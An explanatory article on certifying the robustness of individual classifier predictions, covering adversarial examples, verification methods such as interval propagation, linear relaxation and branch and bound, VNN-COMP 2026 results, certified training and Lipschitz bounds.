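# Certifying the robustness of individual predictions, and the assurance frameworks that measure robustness one input at a time

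## What it means for one prediction to be robust

A robustness certificate for a single prediction is a proof that no change to the input, within a stated set of changes, would alter the label a classifier gives it. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sensor reading or the answers on an application form, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on certificates concerns neural networks that classify images. It uses techniques from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that software meets its specification or finding an input on which it does not. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how researchers adapted these techniques to neural networks. The techniques require a lot of computation, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend them mainly for safety-critical and security-critical uses.

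Spammers had been evading filters with well-chosen harmless words for about a decade when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that barely visible changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. Finding the very smallest was too hard, so they settled for an approximation. They succeeded on every image they tried and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large (by standard deviation) reduced accuracy to zero.

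A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its n pixel values, with weights of average size w, then moving every value by epsilon in whichever direction raises the sum will raise it by epsilon × w × n. The effect grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than epsilon. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and for weights of equal size the sum typically moves by only about epsilon × w × √n. For a small colour image of 3,072 values, the worst case is then about 55 times the typical random one. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, by moving each value 0.007, about the smallest step that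 an 8-bit image can record. Theoretical work on the causes continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), but certification does not depend on the outcome.

### Scores, margins and distances

Most classifiers compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. The margin is the predicted label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A photograph that scores 7.0 for cat, 5.5 for dog and 1.0 for lorry is labelled cat, with a margin of 1.5. The prediction can only change if another label's score reaches that of the predicted label, so proving robustness usually means proving that the margin stays above zero.

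Two distances are standard for measuring a "small change." The L2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every pixel value. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single pixel value.

The most common setting in the field is an L-infinity limit of epsilon = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. An epsilon of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets all the colour values change at once, each independently by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

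Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, use this L-infinity limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They also run a table with an L2 limit of 0.5, which allows a quite different set of images. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 takes a picture an L2 distance of about 1.74, well outside the L2 limit. The L2 limit, however, permits changing a single colour value by half its whole range, which the L-infinity limit forbids. A guarantee for one set therefore doesn't automatically hold for the other, and neither set has much to do with what happens to photographs in ordinary life. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left, for example, changes many of its values by far more than 8/255. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to changes within these small limits is necessary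 but not sufficient.

### The same label as what?

The perturbation set of a robustness claim is the set of changed inputs that the claim covers, often the ball of all points within epsilon of the input x. Local robustness means that the classifier gives the same label to everything in that set, but papers differ on whether that label must match the original prediction or the true label.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, distinguish robustness from astuteness. A classifier is robust at x if it gives every point in the ball around x the label it predicts for x, and astute at x if it gives every point in the ball the correct label of x. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) relates the two concisely by describing astuteness as robustness combined with correctness. At a radius of zero, astuteness is the same as accuracy.

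The two definitions agree when the prediction is correct but can give opposite results when it is wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a dog as "cat" and gives every image within epsilon the same label, the prediction is robust, but it is not astute at any radius because the original photograph is already misclassified. The definitions are easy to confuse because one paper can use both. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness by the true label and then, a few lines later, define a "maximal safe radius" by the predicted label. The dog photograph would fail their test of local robustness but could still have a large safe radius.

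A certificate usually proves robustness in the sense that the prediction does not change. A system in use receives inputs without true labels, so constancy is the only part of robustness that anyone can check on the spot.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer a third definition, which compares the predicted label of the changed input with its true label. The true label can differ from the original one. For example, lengthening the top stroke of a handwritten 1 far enough makes it a 7, and a classifier that still answers 1 is then stable but wrong. All three definitions agree if the original prediction is correct and every input in the perturbation set has the same true label as the original.

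For photographs at 8/255, the assumption about true labels looks reasonable. Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between every CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest training image of another class, and the smallest was 0.212, nearly seven times epsilon. This proves nothing about all the possible images in between, but it does suggest that a change of 8/255 is much too small to turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. The assumption can fail for an application form. If a policy is open to people under 65, changing a date of birth by one day can change the right answer, and a classifier that ignored the change would be wrong.

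### The robust radius, and a network small enough to check by hand

The robust radius measures robustness as a distance instead of a yes or no at a fixed epsilon. It is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) define it formally in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They point out that if the radius at x is r, no attack can change the label with a perturbation smaller than r. They also note that only a classifier that always gives the same answer could meet a minimum radius everywhere, because any classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs right beside the boundary have a radius close to zero.

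The following toy network makes the idea concrete. Its input x is one number. It has two hidden units built from the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(-x), m = 1.5 - h1 - h2

Here m is the score of label A minus the score of label B. The network returns A when m is positive and B otherwise, so m is the margin wherever the network returns A.

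| x | h1 | h2 | m | label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0 | 2 | -0.5 | B |
| -1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | B |

At most one hidden unit is above zero at a time, and h1 + h2 equals |x|. The label is therefore A when x is strictly between -1.5 and 1.5. At x = 0, the prediction is A and the robust radius is exactly 1.5. This radius is the same in L2 and L-infinity distance because there is only one input value.

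The margin at 0 is also 1.5 only by coincidence. Doubling every score changes m to 3 - 2h1 - 2h2 and the margin at 0 to 3, but every input keeps its label, so the radius stays the same. A large margin alone is therefore no evidence of a large radius. We also need to know how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes.

### Attacks bound the radius from above, certificates from below

The radius can be read off in the toy network, but usually not in a real one. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) recall in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest input perturbation that changes a ReLU network's label is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. So people bound the radius from above and below.

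An attack is a search for an input with a different label. If an attack on the toy network at x = 0 finds x = 2, where the label is B, the robust radius is at most 2. A certificate proves a lower bound on the robust radius, called the certified radius. A proof that the label is A on the whole interval from -1 to 1 gives a certified radius of 1. The true robust radius, 1.5, lies between these two bounds. The best possible certificate for an input has a certified radius equal to the robust radius.

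Now suppose the attack tests only x = 1 and x = -1 and finds A both times. This shows that the label is A at those two points, but it doesn't establish the label at any other point. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks are imperfect searches, so they tend to overstate the perturbation needed to fool a model, whereas a security guarantee needs a lower bound, a figure that is never too high.

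*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how much attacks overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, using a network of fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for exact verification. For each of ten handwritten digits and each of the nine possible wrong labels, a strong attack of the day supplied a first adversarial example. A verifier called Reluplex then searched for the nearest one and tried to prove that none was closer. Where the verifier finished under the L-infinity distance, the attack's examples were on average about 12% further away than necessary. In many individual cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best. An average error of 12% is respectable for a search method, but someone relying on one particular prediction has no way to tell whether it is one of the cases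 where the error is much larger.

Attacks can also fail completely against a model that is not robust. Most of them follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input alters the scores fastest. Goodfellow describes a model that first rounds its input to fixed levels. Between the steps from one level to the next, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow, but the network that receives the rounded input is as fragile as before. This is called gradient masking, and a designer can introduce it by accident. Carlini and colleagues report that attackers had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Those defences had withstood the attacks in use when their designers tested them, and people had mistaken that for robustness.

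A verification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some input in the perturbation set would change. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether each prediction is robust. A method that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A method that returns "robust" whenever a thousand random draws leave the label unchanged is not sound, because another draw might change it. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. For the toy network at x = 0 with epsilon = 1.2, such a method might return "unknown" even though the prediction is robust. Even a complete method may take too long to be practical. Reluplex, which is both sound and complete, ran out of time on 52 of the 90 L-infinity trials with the ordinarily trained network.

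### Why one decision, and what to ask of its number

Researchers mostly report robustness as an average over test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so leaderboards report the share that survives a set of attacks, which is an upper bound. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates this figure for 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The most robust model has an accuracy of 93.6% on unmodified images and 75.28% under attack, and the mean accuracy under attack for all the models is 53.44%. These figures help in choosing a model, but they are much less useful for judging whether its prediction on a particular image is robust.

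Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give an example where the individual decision matters. An insurer uses a classifier to decide who is eligible for a product, and a rejected applicant challenges the decision. It would help the insurer to show that slightly different details on the form would have led to the same answer. Scher and Trügler suggest that a cautious insurer might check every prediction this way and pass the fragile ones to a human assessor. Their test deliberately leaves aside whether the rejection was correct, which is often hard to establish, though an applicant might reasonably care more about that. Their measure is a probability under random changes, so it doesn't prove that every such change would leave the answer the same.

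The insurer would end up with a number for each applicant, called a single-sample metric because it describes one input. What that number means depends on which changes it covers. A certificate for an L-infinity ball of 8/255 gives no information about a rotated photograph, and a ball around an insurance form may include applicants who could not exist while leaving out a common typing error. The number may also cover every change in the set or only the likely ones, and the experiment with noisy digits shows how much those two measures can differ.

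A reported radius may be a bound or only an estimate. CLEVER, for example, is a score that estimates a lower bound on the radius by sampling gradients. Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Some certificates also have a small chance of error, but they state that chance, whereas an estimate might be too high by an unknown amount.

The remaining difficulty is determining which classifier a certificate applies to. Some certificates hold for a modified classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, but not for the network inside it. Others hold for a network computed in exact arithmetic, while the program that runs it rounds its numbers. Carlini and colleagues proved that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165,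 a factor of 4.2. They proved this for one very small network, on the 35 trials where the verifier finished both with and without that training. Designers use the same training on networks thousands of times larger, for which the proof gives no radius.

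## Proving that no nearby input changes the prediction

For a small colour photograph of 3,072 values, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings of each value. That makes up to 17^3,072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits, so no program can try them all. A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties such as robustness. It passes the whole perturbation set through the network at once and computes a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is above zero, no image in the set changes the label. If it is below zero, either the prediction is fragile or the bound is too loose to prove it robust. A classifier with ten labels has nine margins to check, one for each label it did not choose.

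The toy network from the previous section, with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(-x) and m = 1.5 - h1 - h2, is small enough to work through by hand. Its label stays A for every x between -1 and 1, since the smallest margin in that range is 0.5, but only some of the methods below can prove this.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network's computation with a range that must contain it. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the low end of each range with a positive weight and the high end of each range with a negative weight. For a ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the range is enough.

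In the toy network, x lies between -1 and 1, and so does -x. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. These bounds only show that the margin is at least 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5, so the proof fails.

The bound of -0.5 is correct but far too pessimistic. The margin could only fall that low if h1 and h2 were both 1, which would need x to be 1 and -1 at the same time. Intervals allow this because they track the range of each unit separately and ignore how the units depend on each other. For a general epsilon around x = 0, they give a margin of at least 1.5 - 2 × epsilon, so they can certify any radius below 0.75, half the robust radius of 1.5. In a deep network, the bounds usually get looser with each layer. Intervals are still attractive because computing both ends of every range takes only about as much work as running the network twice.

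### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps each unit tied to the input by bounding it with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a ReLU receives a value z, and the verifier has already shown that z lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the ReLU leaves z alone, and if u is zero or less, it outputs zero. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the lines that enclose it:

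alpha × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l) / (u - l), for any alpha from 0 to 1

The upper line joins two points on the graph of the ReLU, the one at z = l, where the output is 0, and the one at z = u, where the output is u. In the toy network, l = -1 and u = 1 for both units, so

h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 - x)/2

Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1, because the x's cancel. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 - 1 = 0.5, so the prediction is certified. The bound of 0.5 is also the exact minimum margin. For a general epsilon, the same calculation gives 1.5 - epsilon, so here the lines certify every radius below 1.5, which is the true robust radius.

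The toy margin needs only the upper lines because both units are subtracted. A unit that adds to the margin needs the lower line, and then the choice of alpha matters. For example, the margin 0.2 + ReLU(x) - x/2 over the same interval has a true minimum of 0.2, at x = 0. With alpha = 0 the bound is 0.2 - x/2, which falls to -0.3 at x = 1. With alpha = 1 it is 0.2 + x/2, which falls to -0.3 at x = -1. With alpha = 1/2 the x terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.2. All three bounds are valid, but only the last proves that the margin stays positive, so modern verifiers spend much of their running time searching for good values of alpha.

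In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin, replaces each unstable unit with the appropriate line, and works back through the layers until the bound is a weighted sum of the input values. This sum is easy to minimise because its minimum over an L-infinity ball is its value at the centre minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper on certification with general activation functions, works roughly this way.

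How well the linear relaxation works depends largely on the size of the perturbation set. If a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the upper line lies -ul/(u - l) above the ReLU at z = 0. That gap is 0.5 when z ranges from -1 to 1, and 0.05 when it ranges from -0.1 to 0.1. A smaller epsilon narrows every range and leaves fewer units unstable.

### Branch and bound

When a bound fails to prove robustness, the verifier can split the problem into pieces and try again on each piece. Splitting the toy problem at x = 0 is enough for interval bounds to succeed. For x between -1 and 0, h1 is exactly 0 and h2 is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so the margin is again at least 0.5. The two pieces cover the whole interval, so the label is A everywhere on it.

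Linear bounds need the same help once there is more than one input. Consider a network with inputs x1 and x2, both between -1 and 1, and

g1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), g2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), m = 2.5 - g1 - g2

The true minimum of the margin m is 0.5. Each ReLU receives a value between -2 and 2, so the upper lines are (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and (x1 - x2 + 2)/2. Their sum is x1 + 2, which can be as large as 3, so the lower bound on m is -0.5. No choice of alpha can improve this bound, because the calculation uses only upper lines.

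Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 gives two branches. Where x1 + x2 is negative, g1 is 0 and the line for g2 never exceeds 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and that branch is proved. Where x1 + x2 is zero or positive, g1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, but the line for g2 is still too high at x1 = x2 = 1, so the bound stays at -0.5. Splitting this second branch on the sign of x1 - x2 makes g1 + g2 equal to either 2 × x1 or x1 + x2. Neither can exceed 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 on both pieces. The proof needs three pieces, not one for each of the four sign combinations, because the bound proved the first branch without a second split.

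Once the sign of every unstable unit is fixed, a ReLU network is linear on the remaining piece of the input region, and linear programming can find its exact minimum there. Branch and bound is therefore complete as well as sound, at least in exact arithmetic. However, 20 unstable units can produce about a million pieces, and 300 can produce 2^300, or about 10^90. A verifier is useful only if its bounds close nearly all the branches long before they are split that far.

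A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of the sign of a unit, as with the toy network. This works well with five inputs but badly with 3,072 pixel values, because halving each range once would create 2^3,072 boxes.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe methods that work backwards, from a condition on the output to the set of inputs that satisfy it. A small example is solving m > 0 for x, which gave the toy network's robust radius in the previous section. In a large network, that set has too many pieces to write down, so these methods also have to approximate it.

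### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact proofs were possible for networks built for practical use. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It starts with values that may violate the ReLU constraints and repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs have failed, and many units never need splitting.

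Its test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A set of 45 small networks advises the aircraft whether and how to turn. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible pieces of advice. The network recommends the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked, for example, whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This property covers a whole region of situations rather than a ball around one recorded input, but the verifier handles both as the same kind of problem.

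The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report much faster results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Their annual contest still uses the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 combinations of network and property and a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Many of the proofs took the winning program about two seconds.

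### Why exact verification is hard in general

Katz and colleagues also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The standard method is to show that a fast verifier could be used to solve a problem already known to be hard, in this case 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to find true or false values for the variables that satisfy every clause.

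A formula can be turned into a network with one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "a or not b or c", the number of true parts is t = a + (1 - b) + c. The unit ReLU(1 - t) outputs 0 if at least one part is true and 1 if none is, so the sum of these units over all clauses is the number of clauses that fail.

This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Setting every input to 1/2 makes t equal to 1.5 in every clause, so even an unsatisfiable formula would pass. So for each variable x the network also adds ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between.

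Let the margin be the sum of all these terms, and let the network answer A when it is above zero and B otherwise. At the centre of the cube, where every input is 1/2, the margin is half the number of variables, so the answer is A. The margin falls to zero only at an input that consists entirely of 0s and 1s and satisfies every clause. The prediction at the centre is thus robust, with an L-infinity radius of 1/2, exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding a counterexample belongs to that class itself, because anyone can check a proposed one by running the network. (Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Robustness is the opposite answer.)

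This worst-case result doesn't make every such network hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas turned into networks with one hidden layer, and four verifiers solved all 100. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and a formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v hidden units, as in the construction above.

NP-completeness doesn't establish how much time the hard cases need. For that, researchers usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, which Fortnow and Gasarch called the week's "big news" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a second refutation,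 which an internal Claude model had discovered, together with a version in the proof checker Lean. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables.

Any exponential lower bound for network verification that assumed the hypothesis has therefore lost its support. The NP-completeness proof doesn't use the hypothesis, so it still holds. P versus NP remains open, so nobody has ruled out a fast exact verifier, though few people expect one.

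A slightly weaker assumption still gives a strong lower bound on the worst-case time for exact verification. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 and that the new algorithms do not contradict. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(v^0.99) steps, or with any other power below 1 in place of 0.99. They prove that the same limit applies to any problem that can encode 3-SAT without much increase in size. The network above grows only in proportion to the formula, so under the hypothesis no exact verifier can always finish in 2^(N^0.99) steps, where N is the number of hidden units.

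The new algorithms make no difference to verification in practice, because they could save time only on formulas too large for any computer to store. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type could start to save time at about 2^6,000 variables or more.

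### What verifiers can solve in 2026

In VNN-COMP, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the programs on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. On each benchmark, the best program gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportion of that. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

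| Program (place) | Score | Tasks solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN (1) | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck (2) | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT (3) | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT (4) | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV (5) | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple (9) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines the methods described above and runs them on a graphics processor. The "alpha" is the slope of the lower line, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent. The "beta" is the set of multipliers that add the conditions from each split to the linear bound, so the tool doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for every branch. Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, came within 3% of the winner's score. Its developers built it in two months with the coding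 agent Claude Code.

SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, serves as a baseline for comparison. It runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Attacks that need little computation already find most of the fragile predictions in these benchmarks, and the more elaborate programs mainly add proofs.

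The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 94% of the regular track, but that percentage depends heavily on which tasks people submitted. Almost a third of the tasks (1,080) came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and both leading programs solved every one. Without that benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN's share drops to 91%. Some proposers also choose networks and values of epsilon that they expect somebody to be able to handle, while others remove the easy cases beforehand, so the success rates of different benchmarks are hard to compare.

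### Training a network to be certifiable

A designer can also make the proof easier by training the network differently. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the margin is positive on the training examples. Certified training adjusts them so that a lower bound on the margin is positive, which teaches the network to give correct answers that can be proved robust using that bound. The bound usually comes from interval propagation because it takes little computation.

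The toy network shows why this tends to reduce accuracy. If the constant 1.5 becomes an adjustable number b, then m = b - h1 - h2, and any b above 1 gives the label A on the whole interval from -1 to 1. But interval propagation gives a lower bound of only b - 2 on m, so training has to push b above 2 to prove this. Suppose the training data also contains inputs at -1.8 and 1.8 that belong to class B. The original network, with b = 1.5, already gives A on the whole interval and labels these two inputs correctly, but any network with b above 2 labels them A. Changing the weights on h1 and h2 doesn't help.

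Larger networks have more ways to avoid this, and newer training methods reduce the damage by combining the interval bound with ordinary adversarial training. Kaulen used one of these methods, MTL-IBP, to train six convolutional networks for VNN-COMP 2026. He then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last two rows use TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the given epsilon alters the prediction.

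| Data and epsilon | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

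At 8/255, the first network classifies 57.19% of ordinary photographs correctly and has certificates for 35.49%. Bunzel's most robust model classifies 93.6% correctly, and 75.28% under attack at the same epsilon. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 75.28% is only an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy, and the networks also differ in size and amount of training data. Even so, anyone who requires proofs at 8/255 currently has to accept a classifier that gets more than two in five ordinary photographs wrong.

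The timeouts leave some of these results undecided. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, 60.28% against 66.04%, but it also has more than twice as many timeouts. If all the unfinished cases turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrow one 72.62%. So we can't tell from the table which network is more robust, only that the narrow one is easier to certify. Timeouts are rarest at 8/255, probably because training for a large epsilon constrains the network in ways that make the bounds work well, which also contributes to its low standard accuracy.

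Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without a verdict. At 1,000 seconds each, they took about 35 days of computing time. Kaulen selected 60 of the tasks as a benchmark for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 63.3% of the 60 tasks, and Vibecheck solved 55%.

### Sizes and architectures still out of reach

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units stable. Another benchmark contains image generators of up to 68 million parameters, including some built on transformers, and the two leading programs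 solved 20 of its 21 tasks. Those networks have only five input values, so splitting the inputs is practical.

Depth and epsilon matter more when the network wasn't trained to make proofs easier. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran alpha-beta-CROWN on ordinarily trained networks for handwritten digits. It left 4 of 993 cases unresolved with two layers of 256 units and an epsilon of 0.03. With six such layers it left 125 of 840 unresolved, and raising epsilon to 0.05 increased that to 231, more than a quarter. Even the six-layer networks have only about 1,500 hidden units, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

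A verifier can also work well and still return hardly any certificates. Afzal and colleagues got a definite answer in 629 of 667 cases on a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, again with an epsilon of 0.03. Of those answers, 615 were counterexamples and 14 were proofs. The network was not robust around most of these inputs, so a faster verifier would mostly have found more counterexamples.

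Some architectures are hard to prove robust because straight lines approximate their operations poorly. Binarised networks, which restrict weights or signals to -1 and 1 to save memory and power, replace the ReLU with a function that jumps from one value to the other. VNN-COMP 2026 had 45 tasks on binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, and no program proved robustness in any of the 45.

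Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are also difficult because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and bounds on such products quickly become loose. For example, if x lies between -1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but an interval calculation that treats the two factors as separate gives -1 to 1. The competition's transformer benchmark therefore uses very small image classifiers, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The proposers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to bound, and set epsilon at 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

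Even so, alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness in just 61.5% of the 200 tasks within 100 seconds each. The proposers had removed the images that simple linear bounds could already certify, so the share it could prove among all robust images would be higher. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but because the proposers had also removed every image on which an attack succeeded, a wrong "robust" verdict could easily have gone unnoticed. The developers of NeuralSAT have started ZonoGPT (2026), a project whose stated target is larger, GPT-style language models. Even a small language model today, with 100 million parameters, is more than a thousand times larger than the transformers in this benchmark.

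## Bounding how fast the output can change, and the CLEVER score

A Lipschitz certificate uses a single limit, valid for the whole network, on how fast the output can change as the input moves. Once that limit is known, certifying a prediction takes one run of the network and a division, whereas a verifier has to start a new proof for every input.

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L × d. Suppose this holds for the margin m, and m(x) is positive at the input x. At any other input x', a distance d away,

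m(x') ≥ m(x) - L × d

The right-hand side is positive when d is less than m(x)/L, so the prediction is constant within that distance. This makes m(x)/L a certified radius.

In the toy network, the margin is 1.5 - |x|. It changes by at most 1 for each unit that x moves, so L = 1 and the certified radius at x = 0 is 1.5, which equals the robust radius. Doubling every score doubles both the margin and L, so the certified radius stays the same, as does the robust radius.

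With more than two labels, L has to bound how fast the gap between the predicted label's score and each of the others can change. Often the known constant applies to the whole list of scores instead, which adds a factor that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) derive for several distances in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Under L2 distance, the factor is √2 because one score can fall while another rises, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 × L. If L is 1, a photograph with a margin of 1.5 gets a radius of about 1.06.

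### Why the easy constant is too large

The easy way to get a Lipschitz constant for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. Under L2 distance, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in the input. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1.

The first layer of the toy network turns x into the pair (x, -x), so moving x by 1 moves the pair by √2. The output layer subtracts both h1 and h2, so its output changes fastest when they rise or fall together by the same amount, again by √2 per unit of distance. The product of these two rates is 2, so the certified radius is only 1.5/2 = 0.75, the same as interval propagation gave.

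The product is too large because the two worst cases never occur together. The first layer moves its two outputs in opposite directions, while the output layer is most sensitive to changes in the same direction. In deep networks, this error multiplies across layers. If the product overstated the stretch by a factor of 1.5 at each of ten layers, the final constant would be about 58 times too large and the certified radius about 58 times too small.

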